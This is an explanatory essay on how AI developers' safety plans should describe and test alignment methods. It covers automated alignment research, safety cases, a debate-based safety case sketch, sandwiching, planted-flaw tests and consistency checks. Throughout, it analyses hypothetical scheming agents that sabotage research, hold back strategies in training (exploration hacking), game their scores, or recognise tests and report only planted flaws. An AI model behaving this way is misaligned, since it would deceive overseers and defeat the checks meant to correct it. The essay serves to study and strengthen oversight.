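Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disputes the common criticism that every AI company's safety plan is to have AI do its "alignment homework". In his view, DeepMind's plan consists of the methods its staff are developing, which AI can help to improve. He compares using AI to hiring. He wants to hire competent people, including people more competent than he is, because there is a lot of research to do, but he argues that nobody would conclude from this that his safety plan is to hire people and have them do the work. He accepts that a new hire may be disruptive, or may produce work that looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it, and that these risks are more serious with AI.

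One answer is that AI differs from ordinary staff because it may soon help to choose and train its own successors. If a charity recruited thousands of very fast workers and put some of them in charge of recruitment, a bad early choice could affect every later one, and the founders might not notice until the charity had changed direction. Shah replies that large organisations already manage sycophantic or dishonest employees, though imperfectly, and that developers can test and correct an AI in many more ways than they could a person. He would be much more optimistic if these were the only problems.

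Critics also answer that a plan whose methods don't extend to superintelligence will end up relying on AI for the rest, intended or not. Shah thinks some of DeepMind's methods might extend that far, though he expects surprises. He says his plan, if he has one in the critics' sense, is to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He doesn't think large, novel projects usually start with a detailed roadmap.

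Shah is right that using AI doesn't by itself make a plan empty. It matters more how much of the thinking people keep:

| What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Watches other models for cheating | Decide what counts as cheating and check the cases it flags |
| Designs a better debate procedure | Specify what the procedure has to achieve |
| Looks for better ways to train honesty | Recognise progress towards a goal they can't state precisely |
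| Runs the whole research effort | Very little |

The hiring comparison works well for the top two rows, where people know what they are asking for and can tell whether they got it. It works for the third row only if people can recognise progress. In the fourth, the employer has in effect stopped directing and checking the work, so the outcome depends on the character and judgement of the staff.

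### When "AI will help" is an answer

A reviewer should accept automated alignment research as part of a plan only if the plan explains which tasks the developer will delegate to AI, how the developer will judge results that people can't check, and why it can trust the first AI agent.

The list of tasks should be specific enough to show which decisions are left to people. A developer might have agents search for training data that makes a model less deceptive, as in the August study, and have an outside group keep a hidden test for scoring the results. People could still decide whether the test measures deception. The developer should also state the conditions under which agents could take over that decision, since otherwise it will probably hand the decision over whenever people slow the work.

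To judge results that people can't check, the developer needs one of the methods that automated research was supposed to perfect. It might use debate to examine the agents' arguments, or show that agents trained on checkable research also do well on research that people can't check. Asking another copy of the agent isn't enough, because it may share the error. If the developer expects agents to invent the judging method, people need a way to verify that method before using it, or the plan only postpones the original problem.

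People have to evaluate the first agent themselves, since there is no earlier trusted agent to check it. This is the best argument for starting with the least capable agent that can do the job, while people can still follow most of what it does. The developer can plant faults in research papers and measure how many the agent reports, test it for hidden goals with several independent detectors, and publish how often it tries to game its scores. A low rate of cheating on tasks with known answers is useful evidence, but it reveals little about how the agent behaves when it can tell that nobody knows the answer.

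A developer can already meet these conditions for narrow, measurable work, and the Anthropic studies suggest it would be foolish not to use agents for it. Nobody has yet met them for judging whether a much more capable successor is safe. Until someone does, a developer can use agents' arguments on that question as leads for people to investigate, but shouldn't count them as grounds for the next handover.

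## How specifically a plan must describe its method

A developer can name a method without describing it specifically enough for a reviewer to test. For example, "debate" might mean a particular training game between two copies of a model, or any arrangement in which AI systems criticise each other's work, and the two would fail in different ways.

An early OpenAI plan to train AI systems to do alignment research had a similar problem. The blog post *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* used a fixed template to check whether the plan explained what kind of model OpenAI wanted and why the training should produce it. OpenAI had described how its AI researcher should behave, but not what would happen inside the model to make it behave that way. It also promised a "scalable and aligned" training signal without explaining precisely what that signal would look like or why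 it would be enough. The post concedes that the first criticism may be harsh, since OpenAI wanted an AI researcher partly because people couldn't yet answer such questions. The second is harder to excuse, because a developer can't train anything without choosing a training signal.

### What a description should contain

Before a reviewer can check a method, the developer has to supply seven things:

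1. The mechanism, meaning what the developer will do to the model or measure in it, step by step.
2. The source of the training signal or the assurance once people can't judge the output. In debate, this is a verdict on one small claim at the end. For a lie detector, it is a set of statements that people already know to be true or false.
3. The assumptions, especially those that nobody has confirmed.
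4. The tasks and the range of capability for which the method should work.
5. The evidence so far, including failed attempts.
6. The result that would show the method failing, with a date for the test and the name of whoever will run it.
7. What the developer will do if it gets that result.

The second item deserves the closest reading, because a description can be detailed everywhere else and still depend on people recognising good work. For example, a developer might describe its programme for provoking bad behaviour in a model, including the number of staff, but still rely on those staff to judge whether the model's behaviour was dangerous.

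### Four levels of detail

Published descriptions can be anything from a slogan to a full technical argument. The examples in this table, including their numbers, are invented:

| Level | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Research area | "We invest in scalable oversight." | Whether the developer has staff and publications in the area |
| Technique | "We will train our coding models with debate." | Whether the developer does this, and how debate has performed in published experiments |
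| Technique with assumptions and range | "We will use debate to find security flaws in programs of up to 100,000 lines. We assume that the AI critic finds flaws better than the judge does, and that judges rule correctly on the last disputed line at least 95% of the time." | Each assumption, by experiment, and whether a new model or task falls outside the range |
| Full safety case | "This model, which only our own staff will use to write billing software, has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of exposing customers' records. We attach the argument and the evidence for each step." | Whether the steps add up to the conclusion, whether the evidence supports each one, and what the developer has left out |

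A developer that promises only to research alignment methods could keep that promise even if all its research failed. If the plan names debate as its method, a reviewer can look up known weaknesses, such as obfuscated arguments, but the developer can answer any bad result by saying that it will use a better version of debate. That answer no longer works if the plan also states what must be true for the developer's version to succeed. The plan still has to say what result would count as failure and how the developer would respond.

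### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. Engineers now write safety cases for aircraft, cars and hospitals. Typically the developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and whoever decides whether to go ahead reads the case and the review.

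*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its users and its safeguards. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks this objective into smaller claims, which the evidence supports. A reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. For the models of 2024, the argument could be that the system wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. More capable models need a different argument, either that safeguards will contain them or that they won't use their abilities to do harm.

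A safety case covers one system, while a safety plan covers all of a developer's systems, including ones that don't exist yet. A plan therefore can't contain a full safety case for a future superhuman model, but it can sketch one by setting out the argument the developer hopes to make and noting what evidence is missing. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute writes such sketches to find the gaps in a method and turn them into well-defined research problems.

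It seems reasonable to require the third level of detail and a sketch in the plan itself, and a full safety case before the developer trains or uses the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Ryan Greenblatt argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that known methods will struggle to produce enough evidence to rule out scheming. If he is right, what a developer has promised to do if it can't complete its safety case will matter more than the case itself.

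Safety engineers also criticize how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly argue, just before release, that nobody could find anything wrong with the model. In aviation, engineers maintain the case from the first designs until the aircraft retires, and an engine is safe because of decisions they make along the way rather than because test flights ended without a crash. This criticism is even stronger for superhuman AI, since tests that people judge are the first thing to stop working. Despite the long use of safety cases, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do.

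### The debate-based sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, is one of the most detailed attempts to describe a method for work that people can't efficiently judge. It partly avoids the engineers' objection, because its main evidence would come from how the developer trained the model.

They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. A second copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and would need a similar argument of its own. The top claim is that the system won't cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting, and the sketch concentrates on the danger that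 the agent will sabotage research by returning false results. Four claims support it:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use, because debates continue to judge all its work and the developer keeps retraining it on the results.
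4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is the hardest to support directly, because nobody has the correct answers to check against. Buhl and colleagues propose an indirect argument that compares debate with a hypothetical process. This process, which would be impractical to run, would explore every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on each line of argument. The developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is usually right.

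The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in a run. The sketch gives no figures, so suppose for illustration that the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and it needs at least ten bad actions to get a false result past the checks. It would average about two bad actions per run. If they occurred independently, it would reach ten in only about one run in 20,000.

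But a scheming agent's bad actions wouldn't be independent. It could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take all ten bad actions in the fifth, and its average would still be 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the argument fails if different runs can coordinate, which is one reason for resetting the datacentre. However, an agent that chose at random when to misbehave wouldn't need to coordinate. A real safety case would therefore need to limit bad actions in any single run as well as on average.

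Measured against the seven items, the sketch is strong on structure and weak on evidence:

| Item | What the sketch provides |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Debate training, continued retraining during use, and repeated debates about each finished paper, which must pass every one |
| Source of the signal | Verdicts on small final claims from an AI that imitates human judges |
| Assumptions | A list for each claim, with "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence |
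| Range | A slightly superhuman agent, AI research questions that don't turn on values, and a setting where a few errors do little damage |
| Evidence so far | Some theory and a few experiments, with some evidence boxes deliberately blank |
| Result that would show failure | An error rate above ε, but no value for ε and no direct way to measure it |
| Response to failure | Nothing beyond continued retraining |

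Buhl and colleagues acknowledge gaps and call one of them major. They don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, and the first claim would then be false. As one test, they suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it hadn't been holding back good moves.

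They expect good human judgements to be among the hardest parts to get. They also have no evidence yet for the stability condition from prover-estimator debate, which is that small errors in the inputs won't change the conclusion. The third and fourth claims both fail where a single error could be catastrophic, which they think is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. Three of the four later helped write the objection by Bowkis and colleagues that debate can't properly combine evidence whose uncertainties are linked.

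They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". A developer that published this sketch as its plan would still have to supply the last three items, but a reviewer would know exactly which experiments to ask for.

### Rewriting a vague statement

Suppose a developer writes in its plan, "We will use interpretability to make sure our most capable models are honest." A reviewer might first ask what the developer will do. The developer could answer, "Whenever the model reports on the security of code it has written, we will run a lie-detecting probe on its internal activity." This answer describes a mechanism, but it gives no reason to trust the probe when the model reports on code that nobody can check.

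The reviewer then asks where the assurance comes from, and the developer adds: "We will train the probe on reports about programs of under 2,000 lines, where our engineers know the truth. We assume that lies about longer programs look similar inside the model." The weak point is now visible, and the reviewer can ask for a test of it. With the remaining items, and with numbers that are only illustrative, the statement might continue:

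> We will rely on the probe for programs of up to 60,000 lines. So far it has caught 88% of lies about short programs and wrongly flagged 4% of honest reports. We have not yet tested it on long programs. Before we release each new model, an outside group will hide flaws in 200 long programs and train copies of the model to lie about them. If the probe misses more than 30 of these lies, or flags more than 20 of 200 honest reports, we will stop using the model on code that handles customers' records. We will not train a more capable model until some method passes the same test.

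This version is a much weaker promise than the original. It no longer covers honesty in general, and it states that the developer hasn't tested the most important assumption. A model could also pass and still lie in ways that don't resemble the planted lies. But a reviewer can now dispute the details. For instance, a probe that actually misses 20% of lies like the planted ones would pass this part of the test about one time in twenty, which the reviewer might consider too often.

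### Secrecy, false precision and good writing

A detailed plan could reveal a developer's research to competitors or show attackers how to get around its safeguards. If the plan ends up in the model's training data, it could also make it easier for a scheming model to evade the detectors it describes. These risks justify keeping some details private, such as the planted flaws and the exact design of a probe, but they don't justify hiding the method's range, the result that would count as failure or the developer's response, which would do little to help anyone copy or defeat the method.

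The developer can give an outside reviewer a full description of the confidential parts and publish a summary with the reviewer's conclusions. The public then has to trust the reviewer. Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest that a regulator acting as the reviewer could publish its review guidance, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. Governments would also need to appoint or create a body that can receive such documents securely.

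The second worry is that detailed plans for systems nobody has built will be falsely precise. Buhl and colleagues accept that very specific commitments may not suit future models, but a plan can be exact about its argument without inventing numbers. For example, the debate sketch uses ε for an error rate that nobody can yet measure.

Developers can also publish plans in numbered versions, each listing the conditions that would require a revision. In an example from the 2024 paper, a safety case allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and for further training with up to about 10% of the original computing power. If either limit is exceeded, the developer has to write a new safety case. A plan that relied on the first proof for prover-estimator debate would have needed a new version when researchers found an error in that proof. In its *Frontier Governance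 Framework*, OpenAI already promises updates as its processes and legal requirements change. A reviewer should also insist that old versions stay public and that no threshold changes between a test and the publication of its result. Otherwise a developer could fail its own test and then lower the standard.

The most serious objection is that detailed requirements reward good writing. Feakins and colleagues call the danger "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the system. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of expert opinion, quotes Greenblatt's worry that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, replies in the same survey that writing one improved his thinking. He noticed while doing so that a fault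 could be too rare to appear in tests but still appear in use, and that developers might need a mix of models with different faults to protect against this.

Even so, Clymer prefers risk reports for now, in which a company describes the dangers it has observed without having to argue that its system is safe. That would reduce the pressure to persuade, but it would also let a company report a serious danger and carry on. Another remedy is to have a separate team write a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases. But risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, so these rejections are only weak evidence against using both.

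A reviewer can also give little credit for anything a skilled writer could produce alone. Polished descriptions of the mechanism and the assumptions take little effort, especially now that an AI can write them. Results from a test that outsiders designed and ran are much harder to fake, and so is a record of having stopped when an earlier version of the method failed.

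## Testing a method on tasks where no one knows the right answer

Suppose a developer plans to use AI critiques to help reviewers judge whether its billing programs are secure. Measuring how often the reviewers are right requires knowing which programs are secure. But the developer wants the method for programs whose security nobody can judge, so nobody can measure the reviewers' accuracy or calculate PGR on them.

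Researchers usually get around this by testing the method on tasks that somebody can judge, now or later, and hiding the answers from whoever is using the method. The answers can come from experts, research finished after the model's training, the outcomes of forecasts, flaws that researchers planted, or formal proofs. Consistency checks need no answers. These tests are listed roughly in order of how much a good result would reveal about work beyond human evaluation, though the ranking is debatable.

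### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a test now known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than one group of people and less than another. For medical advice, these might be members of the public and doctors.
2. The less skilled group supervises the model with the method under test, without any help from the experts.
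3. They stop when they are convinced that the model's answers are reliable.
4. The experts mark the result.

The third step matters because people overseeing a superhuman model would also have to decide when to trust its answers, with no one to grade them. The experts have to stay out of the first three steps completely. When a reader stressed this, Cotra agreed that the essay should have emphasised it more.

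Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version of this test at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, which they could question however they liked. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that people had only five minutes to read.

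| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the natural way to score such a test, which is to measure the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. On the exam questions, people using the chatbot closed about 55% of the gap between their own score and the experts'. They closed only about 40% of the gap between the experts' score and the score they would have gotten by simply accepting the model's best answers.

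The test was also easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Each task's results came from only four people, because the researchers dropped one person from each group who had outscored the model without its help. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The group's combined vote was right 81% of the time on the exam questions where it was as confident as the scale allowed.

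A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* found that people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to get the exam questions right. The gains may have come from people answering the questions they knew and taking the model's word on the rest. That works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, but they would lose that advantage with a superhuman model.

The same researchers then tested 192 people on questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both sides didn't improve their overall accuracy, though it seemed to help when the model was wrong. Reports of sandwiching tests should therefore always include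 the score people would have got by accepting every answer the model gave.

For the billing program, junior engineers could use the AI critique to judge a few hundred programs, and security specialists could then spend a week on each. This costs a lot, and at some point no single specialist can mark a whole program. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for multiple-choice questions. It sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist who knows about only one of the options and can say whether that option is wrong. With four options, a wrong answer from the model will match the ruled-out option about a third of the time, so

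accuracy ≈ 1 − 3 × share of answers that a specialist ruled out

If specialists rule out 5% of the model's answers, the model's accuracy is about 85%. No one needs to know the correct answer to any of the questions, but each specialist must still be right about their own option.

### Finished research and forecasts

Research published after a model's training data ends can supply answers that neither the model nor its supervisors have seen. *Proof of Time* (2026) gives a model papers from 2021 to 2024 and asks, for example, which of four papers won an award or how high the best score on a benchmark later rose. *ForeSci* (2026) asks a model to make research decisions as of a past date, such as which of several directions to pursue, and scores them against the later literature. Making such decisions is much closer to alignment research than answering exam questions is.

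Measured results make better test answers than awards, because an award records a committee's opinion, and the test was supposed to avoid relying on human judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its answers from 1,918 leaderboards, and a model has to predict which research idea scored higher using only descriptions with the results removed. On entries from 2024 onwards, small models trained for this did at least as well as GPT-5, even though GPT-5's training data ran until September 2024.

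These experiments test a model's own judgement. To test an oversight method, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts work on completed research problems with AI help and measuring how often they reproduce the correct results. They point out that using older models makes more finished projects available, because those models have earlier training cutoffs. The drawback is that the result then applies to older models.

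A developer could run a similar test with security flaws that researchers disclosed in public software after the model's training ended. Junior engineers would use the critique to examine the version its maintainers had believed was secure. These flaws got past reviewers, so they are better test material than invented ones. But the record contains only flaws that someone eventually found, so a program with no recorded flaws may still have one.

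The main danger with this kind of test is that the model may have seen the answers in training. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement, limits its models to literature published through 2025 and compares their ideas with papers from 2026. It warns that a model trained on one of those 2026 papers could still restate its idea or reuse its references. The safest remedy is to use only papers published after the tested model's training data ends.

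Forecasting something that hasn't happened yet rules out this kind of leak. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes how a developer could do this, although the study itself used past papers. The developer would record and date the model, its instructions and its forecasts, wait for the new papers to appear, and score the forecasts by a rule set in advance.

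The developer may replace the model before the outcomes are known. Predictions of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose the method gives each of 50 billing programs a 1% chance of leaking records within a year, and none of them does. That would happen about 61% of the time if the method is right, but also about 22% of the time if the true risk is 3%. A leak that nobody notices would also be recorded as no leak. Cotra expects the problem to get worse with strongly superhuman models, which could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to check outcomes.

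### Planted flaws

Planting flaws gives the developer an answer key immediately and as many examples as its resources allow. The developer can test reviewers who use the AI critique the same way it tests unaided reviewers, and the choice of flaws again affects the result. *FLAWS* (2025) used AI to insert errors into published papers that undermined a key claim, creating 713 test cases. The best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors even with ten guesses per paper, compared with 71% for the best system in Litvak's test.

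Even within one test, a model can catch most flaws of one kind and miss most of another, so a single average can hide a weakness. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in 30 papers that were newer than any of the models' training data, with at most four errors in each copy. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the cases where a paper misrepresented a source it cited.

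A recent experiment shows how misleading planted errors can be. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a commercial system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind.

| Type of answer | Share the system withheld |
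|---|---|
| Four kinds of planted error that ordinary code can detect, such as a made-up table name | 100% |
| Four kinds that need an AI judge, such as answering only part of the question | 70–90% |
| Wrong answers that the model had really given | 43.7% |
| Correct answers | 35.7% |

The safeguard withheld real errors only slightly more often than correct answers, though a developer who saw only the first row might think it was perfect. The last two figures are approximate, because an AI model decided which real answers were wrong and people checked only ten of its decisions. A plausible explanation is that the model rarely invents a table and more often writes a valid query that answers a slightly different question. In Venkat and Anjali's illustration, a query counts the sites in a state using a location column that staff stopped filling in years ago, and returns 2 instead of 213.

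*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap in toy problems. Models trained on planted errors handled those errors far better than their own, in some cases by more than 40 percentage points. Venkat and Anjali recommend always reporting the catch rate for real errors alongside the rate for planted ones. A developer can do this only when someone can identify the real errors.

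### What 300 catches out of 300 prove

Imagine that outsiders plant 300 flaws in billing programs, and reviewers using the critique catch every one. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Higher miss rates make a perfect score even less likely, so the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, this upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of flaws. Each perfect result in Venkat and Anjali's experiment is based on 60 errors, which gives a bound of about 5%.

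The bound holds only for flaws like the planted ones. If the 300 flaws include 50 of each of six kinds, the bound for any one kind is about 6%. If they are all slight variations on three examples, the effective sample size is closer to three. For a kind of flaw that nobody planted, the sample size is zero, so the miss rate could be as high as 100%.

Statistical corrections can't account for kinds of error that the AI reviewers never catch. Litvak considered estimating how common each kind of error is in real papers from the number the reviewers report and the fraction they catch. If they catch 10% of a certain kind, there are probably about ten times as many as they report. But if they never catch a kind, they report none, and the estimate can't be corrected by multiplying zero.

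Training widens the gap between how well a critique catches planted flaws and how well it catches real ones if the developer also uses the critique to reward the model. Suppose the model's programs contain 1,000 flaws, 900 of familiar kinds and 100 of a kind nobody has thought of. The critique catches 99% of the familiar flaws and none of the others, so it misses about 11% overall. The developer then trains the model to satisfy the critique, which reduces the familiar flaws to 45 but leaves the other 100. The critique now misses about 69% of the remaining flaws, but it would still catch 99% of the planted ones because they are of familiar kinds.

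That calculation assumes that training doesn't change the number of unfamiliar flaws, but training may increase it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on simple tasks using a checker with deliberate blind spots, and found that the pattern of the checker's errors mattered more than their number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the most extreme result. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the model's true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

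Those blind spots were artificial, and natural ones can be less harmful. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment with the faulty tests that came with a real set of coding problems. Training on them raised the model's score by about eight points but hardly changed its accuracy on separate problems. The model didn't get worse, but a developer who looked only at the score would have thought it had improved.

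A developer should therefore rerun the planted-flaw test after training, using new kinds of flaws devised by people who haven't seen the old ones. It should also keep one method of judging out of training, like the detector it holds in reserve.

### Formal proofs and consistency checks

A formal proof can settle a question that no person could judge reliably. For example, a developer could have people use debate to decide which of 100 long mathematical arguments are correct, and record their verdicts. AI agents could later try to prove or disprove each argument's conclusion in a language such as Lean. These results wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument.

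The answer key is only as reliable as the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi cite one system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. They also cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults. Some statements were so empty that proving them meant nothing, and others were impossible to prove. The problems that agents manage to settle may also be easier than the ones they leave open, which would make the method look better than it is. Even a perfect result on these crisp tasks would be weak evidence that debate works for fuzzy ones.

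Consistency checks can go further because they don't require knowing the answer to any question. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes how a person can find a relation between several inputs that guarantees a relation between their correct answers. If the model's answers break the second relation, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

Renaming the variables in a billing program, for example, can't change whether it is secure. If the critique approves the program under one set of names and rejects it under another, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A program also can't be more likely to leak the record of a customer in France than to leak some customer's record. The 2023 paper applies such checks to chess positions and forecasts, and finds contradictions.

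Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Venkat and Anjali measured this by running the model five times on each question and withholding any answer that fewer than two other runs agreed with. This rule withheld only about a third of the wrong answers, along with 6.3% of the correct ones on one benchmark and 3.7% on the other. It was still a better filter than the commercial system's own score.

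Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system where one AI proposes results in economic theory and another attacks them, also warns that nothing in the procedure will expose a flawed step if both models accept it.

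### From tasks people can judge to tasks they can't

Every test with known answers uses tasks that someone can eventually judge, so any claim about tasks that no one can ever judge is an extrapolation, however good the results are. Bowkis and colleagues think that developers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, and that the methods may not work on stronger models.

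Cotra is more hopeful. She argues that if the same technique lets several groups of non-experts match experts in several fields, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. This argument is reasonable for one small step but weaker for a long series of them. It also requires that the technique never relied on knowledge that people had and the model lacked, and the reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues' experiment suggests that their technique did rely on such knowledge.

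Evidence also suggests that judges can quickly become less reliable as the models they judge get stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Elasky and colleagues note that success rates fell in all four of Engels and colleagues' oversight games as the overseen model became stronger.

A stable trend would make the extrapolation more credible. A developer can't yet test a model far above its security specialists, but it can use judges who are far below its current model. It could give the same critique to specialists, ordinary engineers, students and people who have never written code. Suppose two methods produce these catch rates:

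| Method | Smallest gap between judge and model | Second | Third | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| B | 98% | 97% | 93% | 84% |

A's results give some reason to expect a similar result at a slightly wider gap, while B's catch rate falls more and more steeply as the gap widens. The averages don't show this difference because they are almost equal, and B looks better if the developer tests only the two smallest gaps. The evidence would be stronger if the developer correctly predicted the catch rate at the widest gap before measuring it, and if the pattern held for several kinds of task and several generations of model. The developer would still have to assume that the gap between a student and today's model resembles the gap between a specialist and a superhuman model.

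No trend in the catch rate would help if the model can recognise the test. A scheming model could point out every planted flaw and keep quiet about the real ones, so its catch rate would be high at every gap. Hiding the test may be difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can identify who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. The model may therefore be able to tell a flaw inserted by an outside tester from one of its own.

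Cotra concedes that sandwiching isn't designed to catch a model that behaves well until it is free to misbehave, but expects milder cases to appear first, when researchers can still study them safely. That may happen, but a developer shouldn't count on it. If there is good evidence that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer should discard the results that depended on its good behaviour, including the trend.

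### A test protocol

Venkat and Anjali's study is a good model for fixing the rules in advance. Before collecting answers to their second set of questions, they froze their scoring code and thresholds and wrote down four hypotheses. One hypothesis failed and another held only in part, and they reported both, along with every departure from the plan. But they stored the plan privately, so outsiders can't confirm its date, and the test produced only 73 wrong answers, short of the planned minimum of 100.

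A safety plan could adopt the following procedure for the AI critique:

1. The developer freezes the critique, the instructions to reviewers and the pass marks, and publishes them with a date. It tunes the method only on material that won't appear in the test.
2. An outside group prepares the test and keeps it secret. The developer doesn't learn two of the five kinds of planted flaw until the test is over.
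3. The outside group runs every part once and publishes all the results.
4. The developer treats any missed pass mark as a failure of the whole test. An incomplete part, or one with too few examples, also counts as a failure.

The pass marks might look like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

| Part of the test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Junior engineers judge 400 programs, which security specialists then mark | At least 90% correct, and at least five points better than accepting the model's own verdict |
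| 300 planted flaws of each of five kinds, and 300 programs that specialists consider sound | At most 8 misses for every kind, and at most 30 false alarms |
| 100 real flaws that researchers disclosed after the model's training data ended | At least 80 caught |
| Four groups of judges, from specialists to beginners | Catch rate at the widest gap no lower than the range predicted from the other three |
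| The model tries to tell 200 test programs from 200 ordinary ones | At most 216 sorted correctly, about as many as lucky guessing would produce |

With eight misses in 300, the upper bound on the miss rate is just below 5%. The last part can catch a model that recognises tests, but a scheming model could pretend not to recognise them, so the outside group should also try to sort the programs with a separate model.

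The rule against repeats matters because each extra attempt gives a flawed method another chance to pass by luck. A critique that misses 5% of one kind of flaw has about a 3% chance of passing that part on a single attempt, but around a 50% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. After a failure, the developer should have to change the method and face new test material, and the published record should show the failed attempt.

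If the critique passes, the developer could use it for billing programs from this model, with reviewers at least as skilled as those in the test. A new model would need a new test, even if it were only slightly more capable, because it might make different mistakes or be better at recognising tests.

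## Choosing between worst-case and empirical standards of acceptance

Even a critique that passed every part of such a test could fail on a program unlike any in the test, so someone still has to decide whether to accept it. Alignment researchers disagree about which standard to use. Under a worst-case standard, a developer accepts a method only if nobody can describe a plausible way for it to fail. Under an empirical standard, the developer accepts a method if it works well enough in experiments on real models.

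A method can pass the empirical standard and fail the worst-case one. RLHF has worked well enough on today's chatbots for developers to release them, but it fails the worst-case standard because it is easy to describe a flaw that the people giving feedback would miss.

### Building and breaking

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, built its research method around the worst-case standard. The method resembles a game with two roles, which one researcher can also play alone:

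1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a plausible way in which a developer could follow the strategy exactly and still end up with a dangerous model.
3. The builder repairs the strategy and the breaker tries again, or the builder drops it and starts on another.

The breaker only has to describe a plausible way the strategy could fail, without running an experiment or showing that the failure is likely. The story can be that training finds a simple, well-rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted, but it can't depend on an astronomically unlucky training run. This makes the method quick, and it needs few resources. Researchers can also apply it to models that don't exist yet. A strategy that survived would work however neural networks generalise, so researchers wouldn't have to predict how they do.

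The best-known product of this method is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. When ARC announced the report, it called the problem central to alignment and recommended the report as the clearest guide to its plan for solving alignment "in the worst case".

### The vault and the two reporters

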